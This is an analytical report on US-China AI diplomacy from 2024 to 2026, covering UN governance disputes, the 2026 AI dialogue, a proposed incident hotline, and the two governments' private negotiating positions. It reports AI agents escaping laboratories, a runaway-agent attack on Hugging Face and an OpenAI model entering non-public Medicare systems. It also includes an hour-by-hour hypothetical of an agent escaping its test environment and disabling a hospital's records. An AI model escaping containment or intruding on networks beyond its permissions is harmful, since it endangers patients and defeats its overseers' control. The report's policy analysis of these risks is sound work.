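Many commentators say that Chinese leaders speak in favour of international AI governance at nearly every opportunity, while Trump's officials speak against it. The Paris refusal and the panel vote support this view.

Under Biden, the United States signed every text it was offered, including a binding one. The Seoul statement came closest to a call for limits on frontier models, because a government that defines a severe risk will have to justify allowing one. The United States signed it, while China took part in the summit but did not sign. The two countries also endorsed each other's General Assembly resolutions in 2024 and have since both put their names to the Delhi and Carolina texts. The biggest change in 2025 was in the American attitude to international institutions in general. Brookings notes that the Trump administration has withdrawn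 from several of them, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

If every country accepted Beijing's proposals as written, the United States would make most of the concessions. It would have to loosen its chip controls, which are plainly the kind of barrier the 2023 initiative opposes. American companies would have to follow each country's laws on what the chatbots they sold there could tell users. China would have to test AI systems according to their risk and keep them under human control, but its own rules and policies already point that way. It would also pay for training abroad.

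The proposals favour governments that want to control information and Chinese companies, which would gain customers and perhaps see their technical standards adopted. They also favour developing countries, and one shouldn't dismiss this as a cover. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina points out that most of the world has no frontier laboratory, and that Chinese offers of inclusion probably matter more to people there than they do in Washington. A country that cannot afford the best American models benefits from a free Chinese one and training in how to use it. But these proposals concern access to AI, and a government can sincerely support wider access without wanting any limit on frontier development.

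China would lose one of its main ways of winning users abroad if Xi's words on loss of control led regulators to stop companies from publishing the weights of their strongest models. Arcesati mentions media reports in July that Beijing was considering restrictions on access to Chinese open models, but she could not tell whether the reason was safety or the leakage of know-how.

Neither China nor the United States has accepted inspection in any of these texts. China's 2023 initiative proposes a testing system but gives no country the right to examine another's results, and the UN panel works from published research. The Biden-era declarations relied on each government to supervise its own companies, and the Carolina Principles provide only for "voluntary international cooperation". On enforceable rules, the two countries' public positions are much closer than their speeches suggest.

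### The American objection to UN bodies

In New Delhi, Kratsios argued that bureaucracies and centralised control would prevent people from benefiting from AI. The 2025 Action Plan accuses international bodies of promoting burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct that promote cultural agendas Americans do not share. It also says that Chinese companies have tried to use these bodies to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

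The worry about censorship has some basis, given how Beijing regulates AI at home and who belongs to WAICO, whose members include Belarus, Cuba, Iran and Myanmar. A rule that AI must respect local law and culture would let a government object when a foreign chatbot answers a question about its political prisoners. Beijing's respect for other cultures also seems limited. Costigan gives the example of Taiwan, which is developing a language model trained on Taiwanese government data and minority languages to depend less on Chinese models. She finds it hard to imagine China supporting that.

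It is less clear that the UN could impose such a rule. Magliveras, who has a low opinion of the UN's record on AI, says that its current initiatives cannot lead to binding law and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. A panel that writes reports cannot censor a chatbot and probably would not slow a company down. The fear must be about what might come later, perhaps standards that many countries copy into their own laws. This is possible, but it would take years, and the United States could argue against it at every stage.

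UN Secretary-General António Guterres defends the UN's role on grounds of fairness. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him telling the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table." This does not answer the censorship argument, since some of those nations censor. A stronger reply is that the United States tends to get its way when it takes part, and leaves the drafting to others when it doesn't. It wrote both the General Assembly's first AI resolution and the Carolina Principles, and won China's support for both. CEIAS adds that Washington's rapid changes of policy, including brief export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models, might make China look like the steadier partner to countries that have to choose.

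The American objection is strongest against international rules on what a chatbot may tell its users. It is much weaker against an agreement to test whether a model can break into a hospital's network, which has little to do with free speech. Kratsios's blanket rejection covers both. Beijing also makes the two harder to separate, because its 2023 initiative combines safety testing with respect for each country's laws and an end to technology restrictions.

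## The official AI dialogue and the incident channel of 2026

Kratsios's rejection of global governance did not rule out direct talks with Beijing, and Bessent spent much of 2026 arranging them. Trump and Xi discussed AI at all three of their meetings that year, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The September meeting produced the only written commitments that both governments published.

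### From Beijing to New York

On May 14, during the Beijing summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two delegations were discussing guardrails for AI and would set up a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The immediate worry was Anthropic's Mythos, and the Treasury was already working with the 11 largest American banks to fix the flaws it had exposed. Bessent added that he doubted the two countries would be having such talks if China were ahead in AI.

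Five days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed that the presidents had agreed on a dialogue between the two governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) gives no date or agenda for it. Discussions on the protocol took 18 weeks to start. Bessent had expected them to start within four to eight weeks, according to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the think tank IAPS.

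The officials met on September 20 at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices, during a round of trade talks. Lonergan writes that the Americans proposed a dialogue that would let each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency line. 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a Hong Kong business report, reports that he wanted a common understanding of the main risks, including runaway agents and hackers who work for no government. It also reports that he blamed OpenAI's management for an attack by runaway agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and said the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

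Chinese officials said much less. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gave AI one sentence at the end of a report on trade. The Commerce Ministry then called the meeting the "first dialogue on AI" under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only under that mechanism, because officials had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024. The wording also shows that Beijing had placed AI within the trade talks. If the AI talks depend on the trade talks, a dispute over tariffs could interrupt both.

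### The September texts

The presidents met in Washington four days later, and each government published its own list of results. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. According to this list, the two sides agreed to establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" that would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange "in November 2026". They also agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

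The White House wrote that the countries had established the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but its wording was otherwise almost the same as the Chinese list's. The next exchange was due "by November 2026", and the channel was for "SI incidents" (quoted by Stan, 2026, in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, and by Lonergan). The White House also reported that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese list says "AI" throughout, so Beijing either never agreed to the new name or disregarded the agreement within a day.

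The texts match in substance, which has some significance because each government wrote its own. Both are very short. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

The governments differed more in how they explained the deal. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Kratsios stressed the limits, writing that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

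### Shenzhen and the missing session

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the agenda on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to compare their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, a 2026 news report on the speech). He also repeated that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. The Chinese list from September does not mention testing or human judgment as a topic for the dialogue. Two days after the speech, a China Daily editorial supported dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China.

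The presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, gives the phrase as "joint guardrails" and notes that Trump offered no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI under human control. The next day, Bessent mentioned a further understanding on human involvement in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026).

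"Guardrails" could mean rules for developers, safeguards inside models or limits on military uses of models. Without a published text, outsiders can't tell which is meant or what would count as a breach. The same summit produced a figure of roughly $60 billion for tariff cuts, so the two governments can be specific when they choose to be. The United States had tightened its controls on advanced AI chips just before the meeting.

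It is unclear whether the dialogue session promised for November took place. In September Bessent said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and the incident line. He traveled there with Trump, so officials may have held the session alongside the summit. But on November 17, two days before the presidents met, the governments had still not announced a separate date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On November 24 the Chinese business outlet Caixin published a commentary by Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, on what the dialogue should discuss next. Its photo caption still described the next session as set for November. Both governments had advertised the session, so there would probably be more public evidence if it had taken place.

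There is no public sign that the incident channel works yet. The two governments agreed in September to establish it, and in November Bessent still described it as something they had agreed to set up. Neither government has announced a test message.

### What a usable channel needs

Setting up a phone number is the easy part of creating an incident channel. Karson and Koh's design covers most of the remaining problems. They published it after the Beijing summit, when the governments had agreed only to talk.

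Officials need a threshold for deciding which events call for a warning. If it is too low, routine software flaws fill the channel and recipients stop reading, while a threshold that is too high delays warnings because senders wait for certainty. Karson and Koh define an incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or falls into the wrong hands, and which endangers life or property enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets less reliable. The American proposal in New York was apparently narrower, covering incidents that threaten national security, so it might not include an attack that closed one city's hospital.

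Karson and Koh would also use other channels for clearly hostile acts by a government. That makes sense once investigators know who was responsible, but in the first hours they often won't, so a threshold based on the damage would be easier to apply than one based on the cause.

The channel needs named staff on duty at all hours with the authority to answer. Karson and Koh suggest the State Department, supported by CAISI, for the American side and the Foreign Ministry, with the Cyberspace Administration, for the Chinese side. They prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are more likely to stop when relations worsen. The State Department already runs the American end of a line for nuclear notifications. Their list omits the Treasury and He Lifeng's office, which are conducting the talks, so the negotiators would eventually have to hand the channel over to other agencies.

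**Authentication.** The recipient must be able to verify that a warning comes from the other government. A convincing fake could set off a crisis or send defenders to the wrong place, and current AI can imitate an official's voice. Exchanging codes in advance and confirming warnings over a separate line would remove most of this risk. Confirmation is especially important when the incident involves an AI agent that may have broken into government email.

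**Technical expertise.** If one side reports that an AI agent has copied itself to outside servers, a diplomat can pass the message on, but an engineer will ask how many copies there are, whether they can still receive instructions and what they need to keep running. Karson and Koh count the lack of technical experts as a main weakness of the existing hotlines.

Silence after a warning may mean that the other side is checking, doesn't know or doesn't want to admit something. An agreed deadline for acknowledging messages, even when there is nothing to report, would remove some of this uncertainty. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without a shared understanding of how to respond, a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

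**Protection of secrets.** A useful warning may describe the flaw that an agent exploited, which the recipient's own hackers could then exploit. The sender can reduce this risk by first sharing only what defenders need, such as the addresses the attack comes from and which services to switch off. It can then describe the flaw once the manufacturer has a fix. Karson and Koh would limit the channel to technical facts and exclude intelligence and accusations. Kyle Chan of Brookings likewise suggests starting with nonsensitive technical information.

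Even through a well-designed channel, a government can share only what it knows. Companies may not tell officials about an incident promptly, and Karson and Koh consider domestic reporting underdeveloped in both countries. They still favor starting the channel before reporting improves, because waiting could take too long.

Little of the public material addresses these requirements. EconoTimes reported that by mid-November the governments had not said who would staff the channel, what they would report or what should happen after an alert. They may have agreed on more in private, and would have good reason to keep authentication codes and duty officers' names secret. They have less reason to hide the reporting threshold, because companies and hospitals need to know what to report.

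### Why earlier hotlines went unanswered

The United States and China already have a hotline between their capitals and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries, but these channels have a poor record in crises.

Calls on the hotline went unanswered in two earlier crises, according to Karson and Koh. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia. The United States called the bombing a mistake. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days.

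The defence line was no more effective. China left it dormant when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and again in 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. China didn't formally suspend the line either time, but after Pelosi's visit it cancelled several related military dialogues, which made the line useless in practice. The line is also slow, because a call requires 48 hours' notice.

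Karson and Koh see these silences mainly as political, with Beijing refusing American calls to show its displeasure. Two other factors seem likely to have contributed. Chinese officials cannot say much on a call until the leadership has settled on a position, which took days in 2001. Beijing has also long suspected that crisis lines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to its coast, which it wants them to stop doing.

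In all four crises, one government was angry about something the other had deliberately done or was suspected of doing. A runaway AI agent is closer to an industrial accident, and a government that wants its hospitals working again has a reason to answer. But it may have to decide whether to believe the incident was an accident before anyone can prove it. Governments would still take just as long to settle on a position, unless duty officers could exchange technical facts without asking permission first. This is why Karson and Koh want regular messages in quiet periods, so that using the line becomes routine and someone would have to decide not to use it.

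The two militaries are working on their own arrangements. China's list from September includes a promise to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which suggests that the present arrangements are inadequate.

### A hospital attack, hour by hour

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise at OpenAI, a model got into parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service that were not open to the public. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Suppose a worse incident, in which an American company is testing an agent's hacking skills and the agent escapes from its test environment. It moves through rented servers in a third country into the network of a hospital in a large Chinese city, and locks the staff out of the patient records. The timings below are invented, and a real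 case could go faster.

| Time after the break-in | Without the channel | With the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 2 | Surgeons postpone operations and ambulances go elsewhere. Neither government knows the cause. | The same. |
| Hour 4 | Chinese investigators trace the traffic to servers that an American company rents. The skill of the attack makes them suspect a US agency. | They have the same suspicion, but the duty officer sends Washington the server addresses and asks for help. |
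| Hour 5 | The investigators report a probable American attack to their superiors. | Washington acknowledges the message. CAISI asks the main developers whether they recognise the addresses. |
| Hour 7 | The agent is still running. Officials disconnect other hospitals as a precaution and discuss retaliation. | The company recognises its servers and stops the agent. |
| Hour 12 | The company notices the strange traffic, stops the agent and tells CAISI. American officials look for somebody to call. | Washington has sent a list of affected machines and advice on closing the way in. The hospital starts restoring its records. |
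| Hour 24 | The US embassy gives the Foreign Ministry a note, which the ministry passes on to technical staff. Chinese media have already accused Washington. | The two sides have a written timeline. Beijing may still protest in public. |
| Hour 60 | The defence line could carry its first call, if Washington asked for one at hour 12. | Engineers discuss the flaw itself, now that the manufacturer has a repair. |

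In this example, the channel helps stop the agent five hours sooner, though it does nothing for patients in the first few hours. It also gets an explanation to Beijing before its leaders have committed themselves to a different one. This second benefit is probably larger, because a government finds it hard to take back a public accusation against a rival.

Most of this depends on the message at hour 4. The Chinese duty officer would have to admit to a rival that a hospital is down and China needs help, probably while superiors are calling the outage an American attack. If the officer needs their permission to send the message, the outcomes in the table's two columns may be much the same. The outcome is also worse if the company fails to recognise the addresses or hides what it knows. Washington could then reply only that it has no information, which is also what it would say if one of its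 own agencies were responsible. Announcing the minute at which the agent will stop, and then stopping it, would be more persuasive than a denial, although a government running the attack could do the same.

The case is harder with the countries reversed. If criminals ran an agent on a Chinese open-weight model and attacked an American hospital, nobody in Beijing could switch it off. The developer might know how the model tends to behave and which safeguards the criminals had removed, and the channel could carry that information. This would help the defenders somewhat but wouldn't end the attack.

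### Is the talk a substitute for action?

Sceptics have considerable evidence on their side. Six months of summits produced a dialogue with one confirmed session, a channel that may not exist yet and guardrails that neither president has described. As Lonergan points out, none of this would restrain either country's AI development. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also prize AI as a means of competing, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Leaders in that position can find a dialogue convenient because they can point to it when the public presses them to act. China might also demand concessions merely for taking part, as it has with earlier mechanisms.

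Another worry is that talks about incidents crowd out talks about preventing them. Abiri thinks the dialogue should now turn to what developers must do before they release a system, for which an incident channel is a poor substitute.

A warning can be valuable even between governments that agree on nothing else. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and remained enemies. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft from a carrier towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership what the aircraft were for. The message did not limit either country's forces, but it gave Soviet leaders less reason to misread the flights.

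An AI channel would take little to set up, and under Karson and Koh's design neither side would have to give up anything to join. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) makes a similar case for the September summit as a whole. The article reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, so the dialogue probably did not displace a stricter agreement. The sceptics are right that neither side has limited itself, but that does not make the channel useless. Its main weakness is that it may not work when someone needs it. The governments could easily check this by sending each other a test message every week and timing the replies.

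## What has come out of the closed rooms

The texts of September 2026 record what the two governments agreed to announce, but not what each side asked for, offered or refused in the negotiations. Even these closed-door positions may not reflect what a government really thinks, because negotiators can bluff in private too. An official who dismisses a risk in talks may be bargaining, or may have no instructions on the subject.

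### Five kinds of evidence

Internal documents, such as minutes, draft texts and negotiators' instructions, would be the best evidence. Officials write these at the time and for colleagues, so they have less reason to posture, though note-takers tend to make their own side sound more persuasive than it was. Outsiders mostly have to rely on readouts, the summaries that governments publish after meetings. A readout is most believable where it includes something awkward for the government that issued it, or where the other government's version agrees.

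The next kind of evidence is the recollections of named participants. They have some reason to be careful, because colleagues can contradict them, but they also have their own records to defend. The best-known witnesses to the 2023 and 2024 talks served under President Biden, and they would look better if China was the reason the talks achieved so little.

Officials can speak more frankly when they are anonymous, but readers can't judge their motives. Before the Geneva meeting of May 2024, a senior White House official told reporters that the two sides would exchange views and were not seeking any particular result, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. But *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), citing four people who attended, reports that the American delegation arrived with high hopes. The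 official was probably lowering expectations in case the meeting went badly.

People in unofficial dialogues hear a wide range of views, but from participants who cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf. In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drawing on seven years of talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University, says such talks let people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". One participant in unofficial dialogues told DefenseScoop (2024) that AI would probably not have reached the agenda of the 2023 presidential summit without this groundwork. In the transcript of ChinaTalk's podcast *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* (May 2026), Julian Gewirtz, former senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, stresses how hard the administration itself pushed. Both may be right, but each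 speaker credits their own group.

Hints in semi-official media are the weakest evidence. An account tied to a state broadcaster may be passing on a message from the leadership, guessing at what the leadership wants, or writing for a patriotic audience, and the government can disown its posts in all three cases.

This order is only rough, because four unnamed people who attended a meeting may know more about it than a famous person who heard about it afterwards.

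### Geneva, May 2024

In Bangkok in January 2024, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi prepared for the Geneva meeting. They made progress toward starting a dialogue in the spring, Magnier reported in *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues*. About nine officials from each side met in a Geneva hotel on May 14 and talked for seven hours, according to The Japan Times (2024).

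Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security at the White House, led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. The Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, also sent people. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. His delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

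Both governments called the talks constructive, and each left the other's main complaint out of its readout. The White House wrote that the United States had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and did not mention chips. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's version, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, recorded a stern protest against American restrictions and support for a leading role for the UN, but did not mention misuse by China. Neither government mentioned loss of control. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* cited unnamed observers who praised China's responsible attitude and blamed Washington's "obsession" with competition.

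Accounts given two years later, as the governments prepared to talk again, were harsher. The four attendees who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said the Chinese officials had treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and had quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports private American complaints that Beijing had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials. Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) similarly describes American technical experts facing Chinese foreign policy experts who wanted the chip controls lifted. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, called the meeting "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda. A few months after the meeting, the United States convened national AI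 safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

The official lists only partly support the story about mismatched expertise. China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator all deal with AI at home. The two leading Americans were also policy officials, and Karman Lucero writes in Project Syndicate that both worked mainly on emerging-technology policy. Singer may still be right about the individuals, because their knowledge can't be judged from a list of agencies. The delegations differed more clearly in their leadership. Yang's job was to manage relations with the United States, and someone in that job would naturally treat AI as part of a larger dispute that included chips.

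Accounts differ even on what the meeting was about. The White House official who briefed reporters beforehand spoke of the technical risks of advanced systems. A July 2026 commentary from Brookings says that the talks focused on military applications, which neither readout mentions, while The Japan Times reported that both sides stressed a wish to avoid a nuclear war started by a computer. The meeting lasted seven hours, long enough to cover all of these. Sullivan is less critical of the meeting than the attendees are. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), where he argues for new talks, he concedes that it produced no significant results but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work.

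Chinese officials took the same position on export controls in private and in public. They complained about the controls for part of the day and then published the complaint. Singer adds that a "chips for safety" trade, in which Washington would loosen the controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures, was rejected in 2024. He doesn't say who proposed it or whether it came up in Geneva.

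China's public and closed-door positions on loss of control do seem to have differed. Six months earlier, China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which accepts that frontier models could cause serious harm. If the four attendees are right, its diplomats then treated loss of control, one of the gravest of those harms, as an academic question. But the declaration only commits governments to study the risks, and an official can support studying a risk he considers remote.

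A Chinese delegate might describe the day differently, as seven hours in which the Americans wanted to discuss hypothetical disasters and would not discuss a policy that was already hurting Chinese companies.

### Trump's speeches and his Treasury secretary's proposals

When Biden's team handed over to Trump's, Sullivan urged his successors to continue the AI dialogue. He told the Los Angeles Times that they did not seem very interested. By May 2026 this had changed. Officials told the newspaper that before Trump's trip to Beijing they had quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel. In the same article, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal discussions on AI governance with China. Within days the presidents agreed on a dialogue. Mehta may have been right about most policymakers,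 but this agreement needed the support of only a few people around the president.

The sharpest contrast between public statements and negotiations came in September. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying at a public event on September 8 that the United States could not pause AI development "because the Chinese won't pause". On September 20, he proposed the incident notification system to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and argued for more transparency between the two countries. Two days later, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On September 24, the morning of the White House summit, he posted that "super intelligence" would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department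 of Justice). The same day, the two governments announced the AI dialogue and the incident channel.

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, takes this as a sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy do not fully match. But Bessent described his proposal to reporters on the evening he made it (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*), so for the most part two members of one administration were saying different things in public. Rejecting UN regulation also does not rule out a telephone line to Beijing. Trump's wish to leave things exactly where they are is harder to reconcile with an agreement made hours later, unless he meant only that he would put no new limits on developers.

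Some American positions stayed out of public view, and they suggest more concern about the technology than the president was expressing. The Los Angeles Times reported that Bessent had advised colleagues to have the government review new models before release, after leading bankers told him how exposed their systems were. When word of possible oversight upset the industry, the White House sent its allies a memo promising that any reviews would be voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, describes what followed as effectively a secret licensing system. The government had not published the rules by September, and several organisations had sued to obtain them. The think tank also cites a Reuters report that Washington had suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about cyberattacks.

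None of this is a private offer to accept limits. Self-policing would leave companies free to decide what counts as misconduct. The secret rules exempt Chinese open-weight models, so Washington was not asking Beijing to match them. No leak has suggested that American officials privately favour the international regulation that Trump rejects in his speeches.

The pattern repeated in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation. He also announced the unexplained guardrails. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare their methods of testing models.

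In his September post, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI where it was and added, "That is China's position also." That line could matter more than the rest of the post. A few hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. If Chinese officials had told the Americans that they too opposed new limits, then Beijing was less cooperative in private than Xi sounds in public. But outsiders cannot tell whether they did or whether Trump simply attributed his own view to Xi, who did not call for any particular limit when he spoke about human control.

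### What Chinese officials and experts have told Americans

Beijing was slow to agree to talk about AI. Gewirtz recalls that when Biden's team tried to put AI safety on the agenda for the two presidents, the initial response was a "cold shoulder". Chinese officials disliked discussing it while competition was intensifying and were unhappy about the export controls. They relented, he thinks, after they saw that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that taking part had few downsides for them.

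Gewirtz gives no dates for the refusals, but they must have come before the presidents met at Woodside in November 2023. Xi launched his Global AI Governance Initiative that October, so China was probably more cooperative in its public statements than in its dealings with Washington for at least part of that year. But the initiative was about the UN and developing countries, and a government can sincerely want global talks while avoiding bilateral ones with a rival.

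Sullivan had a better impression of Xi and Wang Yi. In his account, they seemed to understand in private that the technology required some cooperation, and they authorised the talks, but with much less urgency than the Americans felt. This could explain why the delegation in Geneva had so little to offer. The two leaders could also have been agreeing out of politeness.

American officials disagree about whether the indifference in Geneva was genuine. Sullivan thinks it largely was. He says the Chinese government found talk of loss of control abstract because the country's companies were concentrating on using AI in industry. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China was uninterested in artificial general intelligence (AI that could do any intellectual task a person can) or ignorant of its risks. He points out that the heads of leading Chinese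 laboratories have complained openly that they lack the computing power to keep up. Their complaints are good evidence that Chinese engineers wanted to reach the frontier, but weaker evidence of what the Chinese diplomats in Geneva understood or believed.

By 2025 the question was open inside the Chinese system as well. That September, Matt Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, asked some of the people involved in the second AI Safety Governance Framework what its new passages on misuse and lock of control meant. He told ChinaTalk that they essentially replied that the subject was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it. Their answer is a reason not to read the published framework as settled policy. However, it is a second-hand summary of a few conversations with people who were working on technical standards, well below the leadership.

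Sheehan's contacts, who deal with different parts of the bureaucracy, gave conflicting reports of how officials reacted to Claude Mythos Preview. Some officials apparently saw the model as another hacking tool of a kind they already knew how to handle, while others seemed shaken and wanted to talk. Sheehan guessed in May that Washington was pushing for the dialogue more than Beijing was, but said his guess was not based on inside information.

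The unofficial dialogues give a similarly mixed picture. Geopolitechs, whose writer has taken part in some of them, reports that the two sides used "AI safety" to mean different things. The Chinese participants mostly wanted to talk about chip restrictions, content rules, copyright and the registration of models. Some asked why a country without a national AI law should lead a discussion of safety. The Americans talked about catastrophe and loss of control, and some proposed a built-in switch that would let people shut down any frontier model. Geopolitechs also reports that some Chinese observers suspect Washington of offering guardrails when its lead is small and turning to pressure when its lead is large.

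In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), Mark Beall recalls a remark that showed some of that suspicion. He had told a counterpart in a Beijing conference room that Washington and Moscow needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination, and the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

Other visitors came home more hopeful. One told The Wire China that he had expected people in China not to care about safety but found that they did. He had about 30 conversations in eight days and did not claim to have surveyed Chinese decision-makers. Edelman says Chinese participants in his dialogue worry about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, yet Sheehan says people in China have long been more sceptical of that danger than Americans. The two men probably meet different people, since someone who joins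 a dialogue on AI and national security is likely to take the danger more seriously than the average official.

### The conditions on a CCTV-linked account

Around the start of September 2026, as the governments prepared for the New York talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published a post about them. The Center for American Progress quotes the post in translation and says observers widely took it as a signal of China's conditions.

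The post attacked Anthropic and set two conditions. The first was that the governments should separate genuine security threats from what is "merely technological competition". The second was that if Washington wants to discuss rules, it must show that they work equally well against American companies. The post argued that the United States should investigate companies such as Anthropic and subject them to outside audits before asking China to restrict the release of models.

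The demand to distinguish security from competition is familiar, since Xi had complained in July about "overstretching" national security, but the demand for audits was more specific than anything in his speech. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States already mostly meets the audit demand, because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028. This reading is generous, since audits that start in 2028 would not obviously satisfy a government that asked for action before the talks. The think tank also wants the two countries to discuss slowing AI development, which gives it a reason to find the Chinese terms easy to satisfy.

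The think tank also refers to a Chinese proposal, apparently from the same post, for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm. That would go further than any offer in Xi's speeches. It also seems at odds with a concern Geopolitechs reports among some Chinese experts, that foreigners could use joint evaluations to collect intelligence on Chinese AI companies. Beijing may have been testing the American reaction, or the account's editors may have gone further than anyone senior intended.

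The list that China published after the September summit contains neither condition, but both may still apply to anything more ambitious. The post attached the demand for audits to talks about rules, and the governments had agreed only to exchange views and set up a channel.

### Which way the gaps run

| Direction | What came out | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More cooperative in private | US officials explored an emergency channel before the May summit, when Washington had announced nothing | Unnamed officials; the later agreement supports them |
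| More cooperative in private | Bessent favoured government reviews of new models while the White House was promising the industry a free hand | Press report without a named source |
| Possibly more cooperative in private | China might consider joint testing of dangerous capabilities | A post on a CCTV-linked account |
| Less cooperative in private | Beijing at first resisted putting AI safety on the presidents' agenda | Gewirtz, by name |
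| Less cooperative in private | Chinese officials in Geneva treated runaway AI as an academic concern | Four unnamed attendees |
| Undecided | Chinese officials had not settled their view of loss of control in 2025, and reacted in different ways to Mythos | Sheehan, from conversations with insiders |
| No gap | China objects to American chip controls | The Chinese readout and the American attendees agree |
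| No gap | The United States rejects international regulation of AI | Trump's speeches; no leak points the other way |

The findings depend a good deal on who supplied them. The reports of Chinese reluctance come mainly from Americans who had wanted more from those meetings, and the signs of American flexibility come from an administration that was about to announce a success. The evidence of Chinese reluctance also dates from 2023 and 2024, before Mythos and before AI agents had escaped from American laboratories. Sullivan himself says Beijing's sense of urgency has increased since then.

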